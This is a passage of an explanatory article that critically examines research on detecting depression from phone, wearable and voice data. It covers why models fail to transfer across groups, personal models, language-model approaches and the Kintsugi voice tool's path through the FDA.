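Some associations did recur in all four years. Students with higher scores tended to sleep less, unlock their phones more at night, move less and stay at home more. But Xu and colleagues describe the strongest correlations they single out only as above 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A real link can recur every year and still be too weak to classify individual students.

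### From 57 students to 5,262 app users

*Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied location data from a far more varied group. Participants were recruited through MindDoc, an app for recording mood and symptoms, and comprised 57 students at a university in the northeastern United States and 5,262 app users from every state. The researchers turned two weeks of each person's GPS data into 170 features, such as total distance, time at home and regularity of movement. They then trained models to identify people with at least mild depression, as judged by their answers in the app.

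| AUC by type of data | 57 students | 5,262 app users |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Age, gender and other demographics | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All of these | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In the large sample, two weeks of location data were slightly less informative than a few demographic questions. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.57 means that the groups' average scores differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation and their curves overlap by about 90%. For the students' AUC of 0.82, the overlap is about 52%.

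Müller and colleagues trained and tested separate models on the students and the app users, so the low figure can't come from applying the students' model to the app users. In the larger group, location had little to do with depression.

One explanation is that the group was too mixed. Walking two kilometres a day might be very little for a 22-year-old in a city and a lot for a 78-year-old in the country, but a single model would treat them the same. The researchers therefore trained separate models for narrower groups, defined by one or two characteristics such as age, gender, education and urban or rural home. The average AUC was 0.52, and the best was 0.65. Grouping people by how they moved didn't help either, nor did keeping only those with the most GPS records.

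Müller and colleagues suggest that students at one university share more than demographics. They follow the same timetable on the same campus, so a student who stops moving around stands out. Luck may also have contributed, because there were 170 features but only 57 students, and each test used only 11 or 12 of them. The students also took part during the spring semester of 2020, when the pandemic was changing how people moved, whereas the app users' data ended that February. The study's data are not enough to separate these explanations, but none of them gives a developer reason to expect the students' model to work for the general public.

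### How much of severity a phone can explain

A yes-or-no label discards information because it puts PHQ-9 scores of 9 and 10 in opposite categories. In *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction*, Terhorst, Messner and colleagues (2025) argue for predicting the score itself, because clinicians disagree about the diagnosis and symptoms vary by degree. They analysed data from 107 adults in Germany, mostly young, who completed the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

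Phone data explained about 20% of the variation in scores, mainly through screen time. Location alone explained about 4%. Short daily ratings of mood and social contact explained more, 35%, and adding phone data to the ratings raised this to 45%. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which is the typical error from guessing the average for everyone. Phone data reduces that error to about 4.0 points, the ratings reduce it to about 3.6, and both together reduce it to about 3.3.

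Even the 20% is probably too high for new people, because Terhorst and colleagues used the same 107 people to choose features and to measure how well those features explained the scores. They started with 102 features and kept those that correlated with the scores. About five in every 100 unrelated features would pass such a filter by chance. The confidence interval for phone data alone runs from 8% to 36%. The researchers call the study exploratory and ask for confirmation before anyone uses the features in care.

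### When a model recognises the clinic

Combining people from several places to make a model more general can create a new error, because the model may learn to tell the groups apart instead of detecting depression. Suppose a study recruits 140 patients at a clinic, of whom 80% are depressed, and 140 students, of whom 15% are depressed. A rule that labels every patient as depressed and every student as not depressed would be right for 82.5% of them without using any health data.

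| | Depressed | Not depressed | Answer from the rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 patients | 112 | 28 | All depressed | 112 |
| 140 students | 21 | 119 | None depressed | 119 |
| All 280 | 133 | 147 | | 231 (82.5%) |

The rule has a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.81, which would look respectable, but it gives every patient one label and every student the other. A university that used it on its own students would miss every depressed one. This problem is called site confounding. The place of recruitment predicts both the recordings and the diagnosis, so a model can appear to detect the diagnosis by picking up differences between places.

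A recent smartwatch study resembles this example. *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study* (Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues, 2026) combined two weeks of data from each of 187 students in the Netherlands and 95 outpatients in Germany, who all wore the same Garmin model. By the PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, 47 students (25%) and 82 outpatients (86%) were depressed. A model using the watch data reached an AUC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 79% on people held out of the training.

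The researchers also tested a model that used only each person's site. Its accuracy was also 79%, with an AUC of 0.78. Labelling every outpatient depressed and every student well would give the same accuracy, because it would be correct for 222 of the 282 participants. A model with both site and watch data reached an AUC of 0.85 and an accuracy of 81%, so the watch data may add some information beyond the site. However, the gain is small, and the confidence interval for the watch-only model runs from 0.75 to 0.96.

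The watch-only model was not given the site, but it could have inferred it. In the sample as a whole, people above the cut-off woke at about 7:15 on average and the others at about 8:30. Waking early can be a symptom of depression, but the gap could equally reflect student timetables, since 140 of the 153 people below the cut-off were students. Average daily steps, which depression is supposed to reduce, were almost identical in the two groups (6,359 and 6,314).

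The study's table gives the site-only model a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.65. The counts give roughly the reverse, since the model flags 82 of the 129 depressed people (a sensitivity of 0.64) and correctly leaves 140 of the other 153 unflagged (a specificity of 0.92). The table may treat people without depression as the positive group. If it also does so for the watch-only model, that model was better at recognising people without depression, although the researchers write that it was better at recognising those with it.

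Hehlmann and colleagues name site confounding as their main limitation. They could not train on one site and test on the other because the groups were too unbalanced, with only 13 outpatients below the cut-off. Recruiting a similar share of depressed people at each site would prevent a model from using the site to predict the diagnosis.

### Why models fail to transfer

The Garmin result depends on watch data revealing where a person comes from, and Xu and colleagues measured how easily it does this. They trained a small model to identify which of their four datasets a student belonged to, where chance accuracy would be 25%. The model was right 62% of the time after training on a single student and 97% of the time after training on 50. Even with every feature rescaled to each student's own range, a common remedy, the 50-student model was right 68% of the time. If data from two American universities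 and two consecutive springs differ this much, a model has many ways to learn to recognize the group instead of the illness.

Individuals differed even more. Another model, given ten records from each of 534 students, matched new records to the right student 87% of the time. Transfer also depended most on whether the people were the same. The best AUC was 0.53 when the researchers moved from one university to the other and 0.54 from one year to the next, but 0.62 when they trained and tested on the few dozen students who took part twice. Some of that advantage may come from identifying students whose usual level of symptoms had not changed. Whether comparing people with their own past works better is a separate question.

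Some differences between datasets come from the devices rather than people's behaviour. In the original GLOBEM study, one university measured sleep mostly with Fitbits, while the other used software that inferred it from phone data on movement, light and sound. The two methods can give different figures for the same night. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a systematic review, lists differences in phone hardware and gaps in GPS and movement data among the problems in one study with just 16 participants.

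Routines also change for everyone at once. In the four-year data, daily steps fell by nearly half in 2020. By spring 2021, students were travelling almost as far as before the pandemic but still walking much less. A model trained in 2019 to flag low step counts as a sign of depression would have flagged much of the campus in 2020, and it would have kept making mistakes after travel had mostly recovered.

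Noisy labels limit accuracy too. A student who scores 3 on the PHQ-4's anxiety questions and 0 on its depression questions counts as depressed in GLOBEM. One of the original four datasets had no weekly PHQ-4, so the researchers derived labels from two questions about mood, using a rule that agreed with the PHQ-4 about 75% of the time. But noise can't be the main reason for the failures. The best earlier algorithm scored 58.8% within a dataset and 52.0% across datasets, though the labels were equally noisy in both tests. Both that algorithm and Reorder also got their best balanced accuracy on the dataset with derived labels.

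Varied symptoms are harder to deal with. Insomnia and oversleeping both count towards a diagnosis, so short sleep can be a warning sign in one group and not in another, and rescaling the data can't change that. Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022) found signs of this in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*. When they trained models only on people whose recordings resembled those of the person being assessed, the recordings matched better, but the predictions usually became worse.

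### Newer models on the GLOBEM data

Later work has improved on the GLOBEM results. In *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a description of two weeks of sensor data, for example that sleep has become irregular while movement has stayed stable. It then predicts the questionnaire score from this description alone. The researchers trained the model to write descriptions that lead to accurate predictions. They expect a phrase like "irregular sleep" to carry over to a new group better than a raw number of minutes.

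The researchers used three of the four GLOBEM years, training on two and testing on the third, to predict a depression score from 0 to 6. Their average error was 1.22 points, compared with 1.26 for Reorder, the best earlier method. Their method had the lowest error of those compared in each of the three years, but the average improvement over Reorder was only 0.04 points. They report the improvement as highly significant, but their test seems to have treated predictions for the same student in different weeks as independent.

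The results table also lacks the simplest comparison, a model that predicts the same score for everyone. Such a model can have a low average error when most scores are low. Suppose 35% of students score 0, 20% score 1, 25% score 2, 10% score 3, and 5%, 3% and 2% score 4, 5 and 6. Predicting 1 for everyone would then give an average error of 1.17. These percentages are invented, and the error for GLOBEM could be higher or lower. Without that comparison, an error of 1.22 doesn't show how much the tested model learned from the sensor data.

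In a harder test, the researchers moved the trained models between GLOBEM and College Experience, a dataset from another group of American students, without retraining. Reorder's error for depression on GLOBEM rose from 1.26 to 3.19, even though the researchers had matched the two datasets' features by hand. The new model's error rose only from 1.22 to 1.43, so describing behaviour in words does seem to protect it against differences in devices and software. Fan and colleagues write that the transferred model rivals one trained on the target data. This is fair for anxiety, where the errors were 1.29 and 1.24. For depression, though, even a linear regression trained on other GLOBEM years had a lower error (1.34) than the transferred model.

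GLOBEM may be developing the same problem as Depresjon. *AttentiveGRUAE* (2025) also ran all its experiments on the four public years. When many teams develop methods on the same few hundred students and publish the ones that score best, some of the progress will be specific to those students. *OAK-Mind* (November 2026) still describes generalisation as a challenge and cites both GLOBEM and Müller and colleagues.

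### Would larger and more varied data fix it?

Many researchers say these failures show only that the datasets were too small and too uniform. Hehlmann and colleagues, for instance, call for larger collaborations across sites that use the same devices and questionnaires. This is reasonable, because a model trained on data from one campus can't learn which patterns are peculiar to that campus, and training on more people makes it less likely to treat coincidental patterns as signs of depression.

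Adler and colleagues combined two public datasets, one of 61 people with schizophrenia or related conditions and one of 48 university students. They predicted self-rated sleep quality and stress instead of depression because only these questions were similar enough in both studies and had enough answers. They tried 432 settings of the model and counted how many did significantly better than always guessing the average.

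| Settings out of 432 that beat the average | Trained on one study | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, patients | 24 | 67 |
| Sleep, students | 19 | 35 |
| Stress, patients | 28 | 86 |
| Stress, students | 9 | 16 |

Pooling data from two studies made it easier to find a useful model in all four cases. Even so, at least 80% of the model settings did no better than predicting the average, and the lowest errors were about the same with one study as with two. Pooling helped most when it made the training data more like the person being assessed. Adler and colleagues warn against assuming that more data alone will improve performance.

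Much larger samples haven't produced strong signals either. Müller and colleagues studied app users from all over the country, more than 90 times as many as the students, and got an AUC of 0.57. Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, used a team of AI agents to search the data of 7,497 people for signs of depression. The data covered sleep, activity, heart rate and phone use, so the search wasn't limited to location. A leading candidate, variation in a person's sleep duration, had a correlation of 0.25 with depression. In GLOBEM the nearest equivalent, variation in the time of falling asleep, had a correlation of 0.13. Adding the wearable features to a model based on demographics explained only four more percentage points of the variation in depression scores.

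More data can correct a model that has learned the wrong pattern and give a more realistic estimate of its accuracy, but it can't strengthen a weak link between behaviour and mood. If sleep variability has a correlation of 0.25 with depression, studying a million people will measure that correlation very precisely, but sleep variability alone will still explain only about 6% of the differences in depression between people.

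Models might still transfer better with data that none of these studies had. Müller and colleagues had only two weeks of location and steps per person, most of the studies relied on short questionnaires, and the direct tests of transfer for depression all involved American students. A fairer trial would record several signals for months, at many sites that each include both depressed and well people, and judge the model against clinical interviews. But transfer between groups of American students of similar age is about the easiest test, and the models still did little better than chance. Nobody has yet collected the data needed to show that they work across countries, ages and occupations.

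## Does it work better to compare people with themselves?

A personal model learns the link between signals and symptoms from one person's data and makes predictions only for that person. Ines, the invented accountant, might sleep more when her mood drops, while a colleague sleeps less. A model trained on both of them would show little connection between sleep and mood, but a separate model for each could show a strong one. Differences between people, such as age or job, can't distort a personal model much. That is part of its appeal, since models trained on one group did poorly on others.

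A fair test compares such a model with a person-specific baseline, which predicts that someone's symptoms will equal their own past average. Suppose Ines's PHQ-9 total stays between 6 and 8 for months. Predicting 7 every time would never be off by more than one point. A model with an average error of 1.2 points would seem accurate on a 27-point scale, but it would do worse than the baseline, which uses no sensor data.

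The model also has to be tested on days later than those it was trained on, because if the test days are chosen at random, it can estimate them from the training days on either side.

### A year of daily ratings

*Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (Leimhofer, 2026) reports a test of this kind from a German study called MONDY. Fifteen adults with recurrent depression wore a Samsung watch and ran an app on their phones for up to a year. Every evening they rated their low mood and loss of interest, each from 0 to 10, for a daily total between 0 and 20. The researchers excluded four people who gave fewer than 90 usable ratings and built separate models for each of the other 11.

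The models used 130 features covering movement, heart rate variability, sleep, calls, app use and voice. Each model trained on at least 60 days of data and then estimated the ratings for up to 30 later days. It used the sensor data from each of those days, so it tracked symptoms as they occurred rather than forecasting them. The voice data was not passive, because it came from spoken answers to daily questions.

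The researchers tried an elastic net and a random forest for each person. An elastic net is a linear model that shrinks the weights of features that contribute little. A random forest can also learn nonlinear patterns, such as low mood being linked to both very short and very long nights of sleep. Each type of model beat the baseline for eight of the 11 people, and seven of those eight were the same for both.

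| Participant | Error reduction, linear model (points) | Error reduction, nonlinear model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| F | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| K | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| J | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| O | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| M | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| H | None (0.05 worse) | None (0.09 worse) |
| N | None (0.09 worse) | None (0.33 worse) |

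Most of these gains are very small. For six of the eight people the linear models helped, the average error fell by less than a quarter of a point on a 20-point scale. The share of people who benefit is also uncertain. With only 11 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 90%.

The study's preregistered plan, which the researchers published in advance, was stricter. It required an average error below one point and an R² of at least 0.30. R² compares a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average of the scores being predicted. It is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than that guess, and negative for one that does worse. When early analyses showed that nobody's model met both conditions, the researchers replaced them with a test of whether the model beat the baseline at all. They disclose the change and write that beating the baseline does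 not make a model accurate enough for clinical use.

The significance tests probably also overstate how significant the results are. The researchers resampled the test periods as if they were separate, but they had repeated the whole procedure five times on the same person's year of data, so many of the periods overlapped.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the sensors. The baseline was each person's average over the whole training period, which predicts poorly if their symptoms later settle at a different level. If someone averaged 12 during training and then recovered to 5, the baseline would be too high by about seven points every day. Something like this seems to have happened to participant I, whose R² improved by 15.4 over the baseline. Since no model's R² can exceed 1, the baseline's R² must have averaged −14.4 or lower.

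The models could adjust to such a shift without sensor data, because their inputs included the day of the week, the month and the time since the study began. Leimhofer notes that the linear models relied more on these calendar features, probably because the features captured gradual changes in symptoms. The study compared its models only with the fixed average. Comparing them with a model given only the calendar features, or with the average of the past two weeks, would have shown how much the watch and phone added.

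No type of sensor dominated. In the linear models, app use mattered most clearly for participant G, and heart rate variability for C and I. Voice contributed for four people, and the regularity of movement was among the more influential features for nearly everyone. A manufacturer therefore can't choose the best sensor in advance, and would have to collect many kinds of data from each person to find out which are useful.

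### Gaps in the data as a signal

Watches run out of battery and people forget to wear them, so every long study has gaps in its data. Researchers usually fill these gaps with estimates. The MONDY team did this too, but it first recorded where the gaps were. For each day, it flagged whether a sensor had dropped out, recorded very little, covered mostly the day or mostly the night, or produced no data for several days in a row. It then used these flags as predictors in its models.

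The reasoning is that someone who is withdrawing from other people may also stop charging the watch or answering prompts. The missing-data flags contributed noticeably to the linear models for four participants (A, C, G and K). But the flags don't show whether a gap came from withdrawal, a flat battery or a week's holiday, and outside a study the wearer may not want to be monitored.

Gaps in the ratings are harder to deal with. The researchers dropped every day without an evening rating because they had nothing to compare the model's estimate with. If people tend to skip the rating on their worst evenings, those days are missing from both training and testing, and the reported errors cover only days when people felt well enough to answer.

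### How R² can look high

Personal models had looked far more powerful a few years earlier. In a 2022 preprint, *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Balliu, Douglas and colleagues reported an R² of 80% or more. As in MONDY, they fitted an elastic net to each person. But they were predicting an interpolated depression score, which used a curve drawn between questionnaires to fill in the days without one.

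Researchers can get an R² that high even when each person's symptoms are stable, if they calculate it across several people at once. Suppose three people each have three PHQ-9 totals.

| | Actual totals | Prediction every time |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 9, 10, 11 | 10 |
| Person 3 | 15, 16, 17 | 16 |

The squared errors of these predictions add up to 6. Always guessing the overall average of 10 would give 222, so R² is 1 − 6/222, or 0.97. But each prediction is just that person's own average, which contains no information about when they get better or worse, so R² calculated separately for each person is 0.

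Smoothed scores can have a similar effect even for one person. Suppose Ines fills in the PHQ-9 every 14 days and her totals alternate between 5 and 12. If a researcher joins these points with straight lines, her daily score rises or falls by half a point a day. Predicting that each day's score will equal the previous day's is then always off by half a point, which gives an R² of 0.94. On the days when Ines actually answered, predicting that her total will equal the previous one is always off by seven points, which gives an R² of −3.

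The smoothed version does so well partly because it uses information from the future. The line's value on day 5 depends on the questionnaire Ines fills in on day 14, so "yesterday's score" already contains information about her next answer.

These examples show what can inflate R², but not whether this happened in the preprint. Balliu and colleagues also reported that their model had a much lower error than one based only on past severity, so stable symptoms alone can't explain their result, though smoothing might explain some of it. MONDY avoided the problem by using only ratings people gave that evening, and none of its models met the preregistered standard.

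### Screening signals and tracking signals

A larger study of patients helps explain why results from comparisons between people don't carry over to individuals. *Challenges in Using mHealth Data From Smartphones and Wearable Devices* (Sun, Folarin and colleagues) analysed data from 479 people with recurrent depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. Participants wore a Fitbit, ran a sensing app and received the PHQ-8 every two weeks. The researchers calculated 21 features of sleep, mobility and phone use, and examined how each related to symptoms, both between people and within the same person over time.

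Measures often related to depression scores differently across people than within one person over time. The time people fell asleep was better at separating those with higher scores from those with lower scores than at tracking changes in one person's score. The reverse was true of time spent awake during the night. A developer who picks features because they distinguish depressed people from others may therefore pick the wrong ones for tracking one person.

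Sun and colleagues also compared each person's behaviour in periods with high and low PHQ-8 scores, and found that people fell into three clusters according to how their behaviour changed. This suggests building a separate model for each cluster, as a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person. However, the researchers assigned people to clusters by comparing their depressed periods with their well ones, so a new user would have to go through and report both before anyone could assign them to a cluster this way.

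### Forecasting a student's next week

Personal models don't always beat pooled ones, even with years of data. In *From Detection to Forecasting*, Gala, Sprigler and colleagues used the College Experience dataset, which followed 215 Dartmouth students between 2017 and 2022. They kept the 121 students with at least 160 weekly records and tried to forecast each student's next PHQ-4 category (normal, mild, moderate or severe).

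The best model trained on a single student's history was right 74.4% of the time on average. A model trained on many other students did slightly better, at 77.7%. Most of the models trained on other students became less accurate after further training on the target student's own data. The accuracy of linear regression, for example, fell from 77.2% to 73.2%.

This result doesn't really count against comparing people with themselves, because the pooled model's inputs included the student's own PHQ-4 scores from the previous four weeks, along with five summaries of phone data such as sleep and social time. The model had learned from other people how scores usually develop, but it started from this student's recent scores.

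Much of the accuracy also comes from students whose scores barely changed. About 63% of all reports were in the normal category, so always answering "normal" would be right that often. The best personal model was less accurate for students whose scores varied more, with a correlation of about −0.89 between accuracy and variability. Variability therefore accounts for almost 80% of the differences in accuracy between students. The students whose forecasts were right every week had stable scores.

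Forecasts were much worse for the students who most needed help. The best pooled model correctly forecast only 32% of severe weeks and 41% of moderate ones. Gala and colleagues gave the model extra copies of the severe cases, but this didn't improve its overall accuracy. They didn't test a forecast that repeats last week's category, or a model with past scores but no phone data, so we don't know how much the phone data improved the forecasts.

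### What language models add

Language models can help when personal data is scarce, because they already contain general knowledge about behaviour and mood. *OAK-Mind* uses one without any training on sensor data. The system receives a student's first questionnaire, the two weeks of sensor data before it, and another two weeks of data from at least 50 days later. Four copies of the model each describe changes in one kind of behaviour (sleep, activity, mobility or phone use). A fifth combines these descriptions, and a sixth estimates how the student would now answer the questionnaire. The system then classifies the student's symptoms as improved, unchanged or worse.

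| Accuracy for changes in depression | GLOBEM (124 students) | College Experience (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "stable" | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Best conventional model, trained on other students | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| OAK-Mind | 0.56 | 0.52 |

OAK-Mind classified about 11 more students correctly than the best conventional model on GLOBEM, and one or two more on College Experience. For anxiety, its accuracy was 0.45 on GLOBEM and 0.48 on College Experience, compared with 0.42 and 0.35, respectively, for always answering "stable".

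Some of this accuracy could come from the first questionnaire. A student who starts with a score of 0 can't improve, and one who starts high has more room to fall than to rise. In an imaginary group of 100 students, 40 start at 0, of whom 30 stay there and 10 get worse. The other 60 start higher, of whom 30 improve, 15 stay the same and 15 get worse. Predicting "stable" for everyone would be right for 45 students. Predicting "stable" for those who start at 0 and "improved" for the rest would be right for 60, without any sensor data. None of the tests in *OAK-Mind* gave a model the first score alone, so they can't rule out a similar effect.

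*PULSE* let a language model choose which phone data to look at, compare a person's behaviour today with their usual behaviour at that hour, and retrieve similar earlier days. The data came from 50 cancer survivors, who together completed 4,112 short surveys over five weeks, each answering up to three a day. The model predicted four things, none of which is a measure of depression: whether positive feelings were high for that person, whether negative feelings were high for that person, whether the person wanted to regulate their emotions, and whether they were available for support.

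| Average balanced accuracy | Without the current diary entry | With the current diary entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model given a fixed summary of the data | 0.515 | 0.601 |
| Model that chose what to examine | 0.637 | 0.725 |

Letting the model investigate improved results by about 12 percentage points in both cases. But the investigating model also had more information, including the person's survey answers from the previous two weeks, so the 0.637 doesn't reflect phone sensors alone. A much simpler program, trained on other participants' diary entries and given only the text of the current entry, averaged about 0.66. A few sentences from the person were therefore at least as informative as the phone data and earlier answers combined.

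*PULSE* is meant to help when people don't fill in their diaries, perhaps because they feel too low. However, the researchers could test it only on completed surveys. They withheld the diary text to imitate a missed entry, but moments when someone really doesn't respond may be different.

Text that people type for other reasons may be more revealing. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), language models can analyse teenagers' smartphone data and predict depressed moods within days. The team, led by Isaac Treves, wants to build an app that would read what teenagers type and nudge those at risk towards more positive thinking. A depressed mood is not the same as a depressive episode. A teenager who is low most weeks will probably be low next week too, so the predictions also need to be more accurate than a guess based on that teenager's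 usual mood. Typed messages also differ from a pulse or a step count as evidence, because a teenager can write that life feels pointless.

A word list can work better than a general language model for identifying such text. *Identifying Suicide-Related Language in Smartphone Keyboard Entries Among High-Risk Adolescents* compiled a list of words and phrases that teenagers use when writing about suicide. On 171,468 labelled entries, the list identified suicide-related text better than language models that had seen only a few examples.

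### Months of honest answers

Every personal model in these studies was trained on the person's own reports, and many participants stopped supplying them. MONDY lost four of its 15 participants for this reason. In the College Experience data, only 121 of 215 students had enough weekly records for the forecasting study. The patients whom Sun and colleagues analysed stayed for a median of 312 days, long enough for about 22 questionnaires, but completed a median of nine. The participants were volunteers, and many were patients with a reason to want the monitoring to work.

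A personal model has limited use even in care. Someone who rates their mood every evening is already giving their clinician the information that the model would estimate. Sensors become useful only when the ratings stop or become less frequent, and by then a new job, season or medicine may have changed the link the model learned between sensor data and mood. The person would need to provide fresh ratings from time to time to check whether that link still holds.

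An employer or state agency that monitors thousands of people rarely has such ratings and is unlikely to get honest ones. If Ines thinks her manager might see her answers, she can enter a 1 every evening however she feels. A model trained on those answers would learn to predict 1, and it would look almost perfect when tested against her later answers. If she gives no answers, the operator can't build a personal model and has to use one trained on other people.

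## Do voice, brain and blood markers do better?

An employer or insurer using a model trained on other people needs a signal that means much the same in everyone. Researchers have looked for one in the voice, the brain and the blood. Only the voice is easy to collect passively, because phones, laptops and call centres already have microphones. EEG needs electrodes on the head, which people notice, though a headset can record for hours. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) requires lying still in a scanner, and a blood test requires a needle, so neither suits day-to-day monitoring.

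### What a voice model measures

When someone speaks, the vocal folds open and close, usually 100 to 250 times a second in adults. This rate is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, and it varies little in a flat voice. Another common measure, spectral entropy, describes how evenly a sound's energy is spread across frequencies. It is low for a hummed note, whose energy sits at a few frequencies, and high for a whisper. People in a depressive episode also tend to pause longer and speak more slowly, according to *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025).

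Their study tested software from Kintsugi, a California startup that spent about seven years trying to detect depression from how people speak instead of what they say. The software reduced each recording to 1,024 numbers that summarised many overlapping voice features. *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025) describes how a four-layer neural network then learned to link those numbers to PHQ-9 scores.

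### Kintsugi's test on 4,456 people

Mazur and colleagues recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and answered the question "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 remained after the researchers removed those who were ineligible or whose audio was unusable. The researchers trained the model on 10,442 of them and tested it on the other 4,456. Nobody was in both groups, so the model couldn't score well by recognising voices from its training data. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and held shares in it.

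| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received a verdict | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Women | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Men | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Under 60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 60 and over | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The voice study's overall figures average 0.72. Jakobsen and colleagues got the same average from wrist movement when they kept people separate, and the best result for the students' Fitbits was 0.70. The studies defined depression differently, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that 25 seconds of speech reveals more than a watch does. The voice study is far larger than either of the others, so its estimate is more precise.

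The model missed 41% of the men who scored 10 or more, compared with 26% of the women. It was also less likely to flag men who scored below 10. This suggests that it gave men lower scores whether or not they were depressed. If the model's scores follow bell curves, the depressed and non-depressed groups are about 1.2 standard deviations apart in men and 1.1 in women, so the model separated the two groups at least as well in men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to treat a masculine voice as a sign of good health because depression is less common in men, which would fit this pattern. A lower threshold for men would catch more cases, but the operator would have to know or guess each speaker's sex.

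These are still results from internal validation. People in the test group responded to the same advertisements as those in the training group and answered the same question. People may sound different when they are arguing with an insurer or talking to a nurse about a bad knee.

### What happens to the uncertain cases

The figures also leave out 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, whose scores fell between two thresholds. For them, the software recommended further evaluation instead of giving a result. The published percentages imply that the model classified about 2,560 of all 4,456 people correctly, or 58%.

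A clinician may well prefer "unsure" to a wrong answer. But withholding verdicts raises a model's sensitivity and specificity without making it any better at telling depressed people from others, because it skips the cases it would most often get wrong. For example, if the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are one standard deviation apart, skipping the scores in the middle raises both figures even though the curves overlap as much as before.

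| Share of people without a verdict | Sensitivity and specificity among the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.73 |
| 35% | 0.76 |

By this calculation, Kintsugi's model would have averaged about 0.69 if it had classified everyone. That may be slightly too high. Mazur and colleagues describe only a training group and a validation group, so they may have chosen the two thresholds using the same people they used to measure accuracy.

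### The study against a clinical interview

Kintsugi then began a study with a stronger reference standard. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes a plan to compare the software with a clinician's diagnosis from the SCID interview in up to 1,000 English-speaking American adults. BiotechHunter's copy of the same registry entry gives a start date of 27 March 2025 and a planned end date of 30 November 2025.

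Participants had to report some disruption to their daily lives, such as missed appointments or trouble concentrating. That makes the test more realistic than a comparison with healthy volunteers. But the study excluded heavy smokers and people with voice disorders, a past stroke or Parkinson's disease. A clinic would see many such patients, and their voices are among those the software is most likely to misclassify.

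Kintsugi's founder and chief executive, Grace Chang, described the study to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2025. She said in her slides, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, that the software needed 20 seconds of sound and that this study had validated it, but the slides contain no results. Kintsugi has published none since, so the software's accuracy against an interview remains unknown.

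One slide gives a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID and a lower bound of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, apparently to show that even a perfect model would look imperfect because clinicians disagree so often. The 0.28 matches the figure from the DSM-5 field trials, in which clinicians diagnosed patients in their usual way, without the SCID. Trained SCID interviewers generally agree more often than that, so unreliable diagnoses would account for less of a model's error than the slide implies.

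Chang also argued that a tool that gives no verdict for 35% of patients would still be a 15-fold improvement, because fewer than 4% of primary care visits now include screening. That figure is based on using the tool at every visit, and it includes incorrect verdicts. In the bell-curve example, a model that would score 0.69 on everyone exceeds 75% when it can skip 35% of them.

### Did the FDA refuse the device?

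The FDA had not turned Kintsugi down when the company closed in February 2026, though some accounts can give that impression. Kintsugi was preparing a De Novo request, the route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Its four meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025, listed in Chang's slides, were hour-long consultations before a submission, about matters such as the reference standard and the minimum accuracy.

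The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, not to hold a hearing on Kintsugi. Chang was one of 16 speakers in the public session. The FDA's *Brief Summary* (2025) records that Chang spoke of an "upcoming De Novo submission" and asked for faster reviews and clearer rules on payment. But Chang's slides mention the study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which could suggest the company had already filed.

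Kintsugi seems never to have filed a complete request with the FDA. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market Without Burning Your Runway* (2026), by a consultant who advises companies on FDA applications and also addressed the committee, states that Kintsugi never got to file. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026), an article for *The Verge* based partly on an interview with Chang, reports that the money ran out while the company was waiting for its final submission. In Kintsugi's closing letter, Chang blames timing, luck and a "distressed market", and mentions no refusal. The FDA therefore did not reject the device, because the company ran out of money before the agency had a complete request to decide on.

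The FDA process was still a large part of the cost. *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter article by Nico, repeats Chang's figures of nearly four years and more than $16 million spent on the process, with another $1 million to $4 million needed to finish. Chang told Hart that government shutdowns had caused further delays and that much of the time went into teaching the FDA about AI. Innolitics argues that the company could have avoided most of this by selling the software as a "general wellness" tool, as others do. But we can't infer from the delay whether the software would have passed, because nobody outside the company has seen the results the FDA would have judged.

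### A model anyone can run

Kintsugi released most of its technology when it closed. *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* lists the main model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose. The model takes a recording and returns a depression level from 0 to 2 and an anxiety level from 0 to 3.

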